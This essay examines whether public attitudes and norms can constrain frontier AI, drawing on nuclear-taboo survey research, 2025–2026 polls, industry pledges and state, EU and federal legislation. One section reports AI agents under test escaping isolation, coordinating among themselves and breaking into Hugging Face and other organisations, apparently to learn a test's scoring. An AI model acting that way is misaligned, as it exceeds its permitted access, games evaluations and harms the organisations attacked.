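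The taboo against using nuclear weapons does not seem to have started with public revulsion at Hiroshima, at least in the United States. In August 1945, 85% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of the bombings. Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* traces the norm to a worldwide grassroots movement, Cold War politics, and pressure from states without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had an obvious interest in condemning a weapon in which its rival was ahead. Attitudes changed, partly through the 1950s protests against nuclear tests, but the United States held back from using the bomb in Korea before most of that change. Caution and the norm probably grew together, since each war in which nobody used the bomb made its use seem less normal.

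### What people say when the bomb would help

If the public really holds a nuclear taboo, military advantage should not easily overcome it. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by asking American respondents to choose between a nuclear and a conventional attack on a hypothetical al-Qaeda base in Syria. The researchers randomly varied the chance of success, as Pacific Standard's *How We Learned to Set Aside Our Moral Qualms* describes.

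| Chance that a nuclear attack succeeds | Chance that a conventional attack succeeds | What respondents preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Conventional attack |
| 90% | 70% | Nuclear attack, by a small majority |
| 90% | 45% | Nuclear attack, by a larger majority |

A majority favored using the bomb when the conventional attack's chance of success dropped by 20 points. Most of those who still refused feared it would set a precedent for other states, and did not object on moral grounds.

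In the 2017 paper *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to consider a situation like President Truman's in 1945. In their scenario, Iran attacks an American ship and kills thousands, and the United States is drawn into a long war. According to The Journalist's Resource, a representative sample of 780 adults had to choose between a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers and an air strike on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. Each respondent read about one of three versions of the strike.

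A majority of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to a ground war. When the strike would kill 2 million, 52.3% preferred the ground war. Even so, about 60% said they would approve if the United States carried out the larger strike, so some people would back a decision they would not have made themselves. Respondents judged a conventional bombing that would kill 100,000 civilians no more ethical than the nuclear strike with the same death toll. This suggests that any reluctance was about killing civilians and had little to do with the weapon.

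Some respondents had motives besides saving lives. Sagan and Valentino also offered some of them a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader in a purely spiritual role, with immunity from prosecution. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* reports that 41.1% took the deal, but 40.3% still chose to kill 100,000 people. Support for the strikes was 67.3% among people who favoured the death penalty and 31.5% among those who opposed it.

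*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) ran a later version of the experiment online in 2024 with 2,957 American adults, and found that their choices depended heavily on the number of soldiers at risk. When the story did not mention American deaths, 13.8% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers, and 50% chose it when 40,000 soldiers would die in the ground war.

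The options offered also mattered. Among people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40% when they could choose the smaller strike instead. One respondent called it "kind of like a bargain". A person with a true taboo would refuse both strikes, and many did. About 70% of all choices in the study were for the ground war, so the aversion is common, though a large minority will set it aside.

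### Do these surveys disprove the taboo?

Several researchers have replied that the stories leave out things people would hear in a real crisis. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment and found that reminding people of the rules against attacking civilians reduced their support for a strike. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells got a similar result by vividly describing what a nuclear blast does. A study of Americans, Japanese and South Koreans found little support for nuclear strikes on North Korea, which could strike back.

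Because people in a real debate would hear arguments on both sides, Sagan and Valentino ran a further study in 2025 in which respondents read arguments for and against using nuclear weapons. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, counterarguments largely cancelled out the effects of most messages. The exception was the warning that American use would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This warning reduced support for nuclear use even after respondents had read the reply to it. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

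The fear that an American strike would set a precedent makes sense only if people believe that other governments are holding back and would be less likely to do so afterward. These beliefs are close to the expectations that define a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Researchers usually treat the fear as evidence against a taboo, because it is a calculation about consequences, but the experiments may show that Americans hold a conditional norm, which is less than Tannenwald claimed.

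Answers also depend on how pollsters word the question. In a survey reported by UMass Amherst, 83% of Americans said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area where civilians live. The Iran experiments suggest that many of the same people would make an exception when told of the rule's possible downsides. Support for a rule in the abstract is a weak sign of a norm, which is why the list of conditions for adoption includes whether people still favour a rule after hearing its main downside.

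Presidents decide whether to use nuclear weapons. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether public opinion would affect their advisers. It asked British members of Parliament, along with British and American government employees, to imagine advising their leader after Iran had killed thousands of troops with chemical weapons. Some read that 81% of the public supported a nuclear response and others that 81% opposed it, while a third of the government employees read nothing about public opinion.

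| Share likely to advise a nuclear strike | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| UK members of Parliament | 19% | 35% |

Only 103 members of Parliament took part, and their result fell just short of statistical significance. The government employees came from an online survey panel and did not advise the president, so senior advisers might react differently. Public opinion made less difference in the scenario where North Korea had already used nuclear weapons.

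These results support one part of Tannenwald's argument, that officials hold back partly because they expect the public to object. They also show that this restraint is at risk, because an official who learned that voters would support a strike to save soldiers would lose one reason to hold back. The norm may be stronger while leaders overestimate public support for it, so correcting a mistaken belief about public opinion will not always encourage caution.

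Goddard and Larkin think setting norms against deterrence is too crude, because each side combines several explanations with different predictions. Their example is accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons, which would do less damage and might kill fewer civilians.

| Why states have not used nuclear weapons | What accurate, low-yield weapons would change |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war would do unbearable damage (cost) | Use becomes more likely because the damage is smaller |
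| Rivals believe that a state would really retaliate (credibility) | Restraint continues because the threat is easier to believe |
| People think any use is wrong (taboo) | Restraint continues |
| People think killing civilians is wrong | Use becomes more likely if few civilians would die |
| Leaders have to justify their plans against competing norms (contestation) | It depends on who wins the argument |

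Cost and credibility correspond roughly to F and p in Becker's model. The last row is Goddard and Larkin's addition. They argue that most researchers treat a norm as a fixed barrier and measure its strength, whereas politicians argue about what a norm requires and can change it in the process. For example, an official could use the norm against killing civilians to argue for a small nuclear weapon. Their approach explains how a strong norm can erode, but makes it much harder to predict when this will happen.

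The evidence does not show that either deterrence or expected disapproval alone explains every decision not to use nuclear weapons. Deterrence is enough to explain restraint between nuclear powers. In wars against states without the bomb, expected disapproval was one of several reasons to hold back, and Dulles saw it as a nuisance. The nuclear powers have held back without a binding rule, since no treaty they have accepted bans all use of the weapons. Their restraint is poor evidence that public attitudes had to change first.

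### Where the nuclear comparison fails for AI

The norm against using nuclear weapons did not stop the countries that had them from building more. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, pointed out in Asterisk in 2023 that the United States and the Soviet Union were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. Developers build frontier models to use them, whereas a government can store a warhead for decades without ever using it. A model may also be dangerous while the company is still testing it, so a norm that applied only to release would come too late for some of the risks.

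The norm against acquiring nuclear weapons is a closer match, and it has been fairly successful. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s, but only nine have the bomb today. Robichaud thinks the norm may be the most important reason. But the United States also promised to defend allies that went without the bomb, exporters restricted sales of equipment, and governments that cheated risked sanctions or air strikes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was weak at first, and states tightened the controls around it after India's nuclear test in 1974. Because the norm and these incentives developed together, the nine-country total does not show that the norm would have worked alone.

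The nuclear taboo also followed a demonstrated harm. Photographs and survivors' accounts from Hiroshima and Nagasaki gave campaigners evidence of that harm, even though most Americans had approved of the bombings at the time. Robichaud compared AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, when researchers could foresee a danger that nobody had experienced. AI agents have since broken into companies' computer systems, so the harm is no longer wholly hypothetical, but nothing has happened on the scale of Hiroshima. If a taboo on some kind of AI formed only after a comparable disaster, it would come too late for the people killed, and possibly for everyone if the disaster was irreversible.

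Violations of the nuclear norm are also much easier to detect. Everyone would know within hours that a government had used a nuclear weapon, whereas people use AI models billions of times a day for ordinary purposes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, software is hard to detect, private companies do most AI work, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can still be useful if it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

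One such lesson is that a taboo on dangerous AI, like a statute, would need a definite target, such as letting an AI system copy itself to outside computers. "No dangerous AI" is too vague for anyone to notice a breach, let alone disapprove of it. Even the rule against using nuclear weapons in war, which is simple and has an obvious breach, loses support when people think breaking it would save soldiers. Developers would also have to expect their rivals to respect the taboo, because races to release a better model create a commercial incentive to break it, much as military advantage weakens the nuclear norm.

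## What does the public think of frontier AI, and is that a norm yet?

By September 2026, Americans were giving pollsters fairly consistent answers about what they wanted from AI developers and the government. There is much less evidence about what they expect of one another, or what they would do to a company that ignored their wishes.

### Four polls from September 2026

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe two more polls from that month, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos.

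| Poll | Fieldwork and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Four options for the pace of development | 30% would stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% would slow down |
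| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September; 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad, the rest unsure or no answer |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Most would slow it; very few would stop it completely |

People who chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll wanted to pause powerful AI systems until someone had checked them, which is much less drastic than ending AI altogether. This helps explain why nearly a third of people would stop AI in one poll and very few would in another.

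Most people also want the United States to compete. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 81% of Quinnipiac's respondents put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, so it was unclear whether they would choose safety or staying ahead if they had to pick one. Reuters and Ipsos asked a similar question, and 73% said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

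The large majorities are partly a result of vague questions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails", a word that could cover anything from a warning label to a ban. The 73% who were concerned that future AI might threaten human survival included 35% who were only "somewhat" concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Controls on who can use a model would help more against human misuse, while tests of whether developers can keep control of it would help more against harm by AI agents.

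Small differences in wording also matter. In March 2026, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey finished the same month, 65% said it had done "too little". Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* gives a bigger example from 2025. Americans were almost evenly split when Ipsos asked whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, but five times as many were concerned as excited when Pew Research Center asked how AI made them feel.

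Polls by campaign groups need even more caution. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 1,007 likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative they saw. The institute favours regulation and chose the alternatives, but its result agrees with that of Quinnipiac, which has no such position to promote.

### What changed, and when

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* has the best evidence that attitudes changed, because Pew has used the same question every year since 2021 to measure how people feel about the increased use of AI in daily life.

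| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The total has barely changed since then, but the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

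Pew interviewed people in June 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, so its series cannot show how the public reacted. Quinnipiac University polled people both before and after the break-in. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September. General pessimism about AI therefore grew before the summer's incidents and did not visibly grow after them, though more specific fears may have grown. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society had risen from 36% to 39% since August, but a three-point change between samples of this size could easily be chance.

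These series measure attitudes to AI in general, and people have many reasons to dislike it. In Pew's survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks counts as "concerned", whatever he thinks about testing frontier models.

Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) reports a Gallup question closer to frontier safety, in which 80% of Americans said in 2025 that the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. A year later, Quinnipiac found 86% support for a similar rule with the same tradeoff. Together, the polls nearly meet the first of the six conditions for adoption, lasting support, because Gallup's came before the incidents of 2026. But the condition requires identical wording, and maintaining rules is a weaker requirement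 than making companies meet independent standards.

### Other countries, and how much people care

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that only 31% of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. They also report that 42% thought developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

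Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 European Union survey in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% said workplace AI needed careful management. They point out that workers have stronger legal protection in much of Europe than in the United States, so attitudes to AI may depend on whether people trust existing rules to protect them.

In 2025, AI ranked low in all five countries when people listed important problems, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It may have become more important to the public since then. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Claims Journal describes AI as a key issue in that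 autumn's congressional elections. But the Fox poll does not show that AI's low ranking has changed, because a voter who is asked only about AI can call it urgent without ranking it above rent or health care.

Voters who do care may not know whom to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were divided. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* found in a review of 218 studies from before 2024 that people in the United States and Britain broadly supported regulation but did not trust either companies or governments to carry it out alone.

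### Would people make a developer pay?

Customers can punish a company without waiting for a law, as American shoppers did when they stopped buying CFC spray cans. National polls show no similar drop in AI use. Quinnipiac University found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. Over the same period, more people came to think AI would harm them. Some of them may have switched developers over safety concerns, but the polls don't measure that.

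People are readier to act against data centres. Opposition to building one nearby rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, which is more than sampling error would normally explain. This opposition can seriously harm developers, since a company without enough computing power cannot train its next model. But of the opponents in March, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A developer could meet all three objections without running any safety tests, by paying for its own power and water and building quieter cooling systems.

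Protests about frontier AI itself have been small. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, a petition against a data centre collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition is easier than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But there is no sign yet of a large group willing to go to much trouble over how developers test their models.

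### Which messages make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* examined whether a different message would produce more action. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction). Each person answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

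Messages about jobs did best on average, followed closely by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though adults under 25 ranked it fourth of the six themes. One badly received message pulled down the average for mental health, so a theme's result can depend heavily on which three sentences represented it.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, ranks messages against one another but does not measure how many people each would persuade. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade six people in a hundred to write to their representative, and one about extinction would persuade five. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would rank far lower despite being almost as effective. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely thought of political action as the answer.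 Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British research group that studies protest, published a stronger test, a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

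| Harm | Score for willingness to act, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Environmental damage | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Damage to relationships | 38 |
| Human extinction | 14 |

These are scores on an index, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. By the end, more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention, though it takes only a few seconds. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, but people who were already inclined to act may have been quicker to get angry.

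Extinction came last in both experiments, but jobs came first in the United States and well behind the environment in Britain. The countries, methods and lists of themes all differed, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results for jobs. Both experiments also took place before the Hugging Face attack. Trippenbach and colleagues argued that people ignore extinction partly because they have no experience to connect it with. That may be less true now that agents have broken into real companies. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that warnings about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate problems.

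A campaign that chooses the most effective message may end up with a different rule from the one it wanted. Anger about water use can stop a data centre, and worry about children can produce limits on chatbots that pose as friends, but neither necessarily leads people to expect developers to let outsiders test new models before release. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that these concerns will make AI a more prominent issue and so create demand for wider safeguards, but their experiment did not test whether this happens.

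### Do people think others agree?

The published results of the September polls cover respondents' own opinions, but not the expectations about other people that make up a norm. No one seems to have asked Americans in a national survey how many others they think want frontier AI to slow down, or whether their friends would think badly of someone who worked for a company that skipped safety tests.

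Some people probably realize that their view is common. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. Polls showing large majorities have also had wide coverage. But a common opinion is weak evidence that people will speak up. Most non-smokers disliked smoke for years before most of them would ask a stranger to stop smoking.

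For now, disapproval of fast AI development is an attitude that most Americans share. Nobody has shown that it is a norm. The missing evidence would not be hard to collect, at least from the engineers whose conduct matters most. An anonymous survey could ask them four questions:

| Question for an engineer at a frontier developer | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Should a developer let outsiders test each new model before release? | Attitude |
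| Out of 100 engineers at companies like yours, how many would answer yes? | Whether she thinks others expect it |
| Of the last ten frontier models, how many did outsiders test first? | Whether she thinks others do it |
| How many colleagues would have to object to an untested release before you did? | Her threshold |

If most engineers answered yes to the first question but guessed that few colleagues would, that would be pluralistic ignorance. If their guesses were accurate, any untested releases would need another explanation.

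### Norms among the people who build AI

People in the industry have become more willing to say publicly that development is too fast, which hardly any of them would do in 2023. In July 2026, some of them signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and some companies endorsed it. Each engineer who signs under her own name makes it a little less risky for others to do the same.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Claims Journal links his promise to slow the most advanced models and his call for stricter safeguards to a series of security breaches, including the Hugging Face attack. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. According to the news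 agency ANI, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not join them, and ETV Bharat reported that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

This looks like the beginning of one of Granovetter's sequences. Anthropic acted without waiting for anyone, which is a threshold of zero, and OpenAI followed once one rival had acted. But the sequence covers only outside evaluation. No company committed to slowing down regardless of what the others did, and a single company can't coordinate the pace. Promises also create weaker expectations than conduct does. Engineers at other companies will have better reason to think outside evaluation is normal after evaluators have spent some months inside Anthropic and OpenAI and published what they found.

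An executive's call for restraint also doesn't prove that he feels bound by a norm. A company that expects regulation may want to help write it, and a company that is ahead has little to lose if everyone slows down together. Chlorofluorocarbon makers supported international limits for similar reasons, and the limits still worked.

Some employees have gone further. Early in September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so he probably gave up a good deal of money. The Straits Times reported that Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, echoed the warning and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%.

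Hubinger's statement shows that people at Anthropic can express extreme worry in public, so they are less likely to be hiding such views from one another. It does not show that they disapprove of building frontier models. An engineer can think the danger is serious and still believe it is better for a careful company to lead than a careless one. If most of her colleagues agree, the norm among them is to build with precautions, and a colleague who refuses to build at all may stand out.

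A few resignations among thousands of staff are poor evidence of a social sanction. Stronger evidence would be developers having to pay more to hire people who disapproved of them, or many good candidates turning them down for that reason. There seem to be no public data on either.

Leading a frontier company still brings great prestige. *TIME* named "the architects of AI" its 2025 Person of the Year, a title it gives for influence, good or bad. At the end of September 2026, President Trump hosted AI executives for a nearly two-hour lunch at the White House. But in Quinnipiac's poll that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. McAdams's theory predicts that disapproval on this scale will affect people who care about it, but executives may care much more about the opinions of investors, presidents and other engineers,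 who mostly reward being first.

### Two attempts to write the norm down

Before the events of 2026, two groups of campaigners had tried to specify what people should condemn. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Trump's ally Steve Bannon, but not the heads of the leading AI companies.

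The second condition is unusual because it makes public opinion part of the rule. Current polls suggest that the condition is far from being met. But it would be hard to tell when a company had broken the ban. Developers improve their models step by step, and engineers could disagree for years about which step led to superintelligence, so anyone who took a particular step would be unlikely to lose the respect of colleagues for it.

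The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 to forbid particular uses and behaviours of AI. Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting a system copy itself without permission. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations supported it at launch, and a few staff members of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed as individuals. Crossing one of these red lines is a more definite act for people to condemn than building superintelligence.

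## Have changed attitudes produced binding AI rules so far?

By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI safety and the European Union had adopted its AI Act, but Congress had not passed a general statute. Public concern alone does not explain when these laws passed. California's governor vetoed a safety bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025, although Pew's surveys found almost no change in Americans' concern about AI between those years.

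### A veto, then laws in three states

California's SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it in August 2024 despite opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic won some amendments and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky.

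Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law.

| Duty on the developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
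| Write and publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No | No |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |

The two California bills are close to a controlled comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor. National concern about AI was steady, no AI disaster had occurred, and the same party ran the state. The main differences were that SB 53 dropped the most demanding duties and Anthropic endorsed it. This suggests that weaker requirements and a company's support mattered more than any change in attitudes. Public concern might still explain why legislators returned to the subject so soon after a veto.

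Companies probably also resist less as more states legislate. A developer that publishes a safety plan for California can send much the same document to New York, so the second law takes less work to comply with than the first. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the New York act after Hochul amended it. Laws could spread from state to state this way even if nobody's attitude changed.

Illinois followed with its own frontier safety law, SB 315, in July 2026. California returned to the subject in September with SB 813 and AB 1405, two bills from early 2025 about who checks AI systems. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and AB 1405 began as a register of AI auditors with a way to report their misconduct.

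### The European Union started earlier

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the alarm about AI in 2023 cannot have prompted it. Officials modelled the Act on the EU's product-safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a machine or a toy is safe before selling it.

ChatGPT did affect what went into the Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed stronger duties for the general-purpose models behind such products. The final 2024 text requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. France, Germany and Italy had resisted binding rules for these models, partly to protect European AI companies. To show that public pressure produced the duties, we would need evidence that politicians were responding to voters, because the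 dates fit just as well with politicians having tried ChatGPT and worried about it themselves.

Public attitudes also did not stop the EU from postponing AI rules that the public probably wanted. Most Europeans said in 2025 that AI at work needed careful management. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, nevertheless postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. The Commission had proposed the delay because technical standards were late and companies complained about the burden.

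### Agents that broke into other companies' systems

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the main aim was to find out how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

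The break-ins came too late to explain the 2025 laws. They probably did not produce the Illinois law either, because the legislature there normally finishes its regular session by the end of May. They may have helped California's two bills, which had been waiting for more than a year. But California's two-year session also ended that August, and any bill not passed by then would have died.

The break-ins were unusual focusing events because nobody died and most people saw no damage. Quinnipiac's polls found no visible rise in general pessimism about AI afterwards. Lawmakers' proposals are better evidence of an effect. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a framework by Senator Maria Cantwell that would require developers to report any loss of control over autonomous agents. It also describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and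 Chris Murphy that would make the developers and operators of agents liable for hacking. Both remedies address the kind of incident that occurred, much as flogging was a response to the garrotting that Dicey described. General unease about AI would not have led lawmakers to these remedies. The incidents may therefore have influenced officials directly, without first changing public attitudes.

The White House accord of 29 September also followed the break-ins. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left room for later regulation but consisted largely of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A company might have signed because it wanted oversight or because it hoped to head off a statute,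 so the signatures are weak evidence of attitudes in the industry.

### Congress and the states

In 2025, Congress came closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing a federal one. In May, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The ban's opponents included governors, child-safety campaigners and musicians worried about AI copies of their voices, so the vote is poor evidence of support for frontier AI safety. In December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

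Several members of Congress had proposed federal rules by the end of 2026.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments; let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
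| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut their systems down; let the homeland security secretary order it after certain catastrophic incidents |
| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Create a federal process for testing and verifying models |

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, so at least one draft was ready when the incidents gave Congress a reason to act. But supporters of regulation had not agreed on a single bill. In December, AP reported no clear consensus on which ideas a final law would include, or on whether a federal law should override state ones.

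This last dispute is about pre-emption, the power of a federal law to displace state laws. Suppose a federal act requires an audit every two years and doesn't mention whistleblowers, while one state requires a yearly audit and protects whistleblowers. Full pre-emption would remove both state rules. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would displace only state rules on matters the bill itself covers. In the example, that would remove the yearly audit but leave the whistleblower protection. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was revising the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would leave both rules in place. Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes.

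Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities in the new Congress at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. The Democrats would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes normally required to end a Senate debate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

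Trump has objected to anything that might slow the industry. The Cato Institute, which favours light regulation, expects his veto to block the more demanding bills. Judging by the vote counts, that seems likely unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him. Some already have, joining Democrats in proposals to slow AI down. In November, Republicans and Democrats also launched an AI safety caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members.

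A bill partly about electricity prices was moving faster. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which directs federal regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. The bill would also change how the government issues permits for large projects, so senators had other reasons to vote for it. Even so, 73 votes is more than the 67 needed to override a veto.

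### What the AI industry's money bought

Two networks of political committees, both funded mostly by people in technology, spent heavily on opposite sides of the 2026 elections. The figures for their spending and results come from a syndicated report published by NDTV Profit.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light regulation under one national law |
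| Well-known backers | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | The investor Marc Andreessen; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided |

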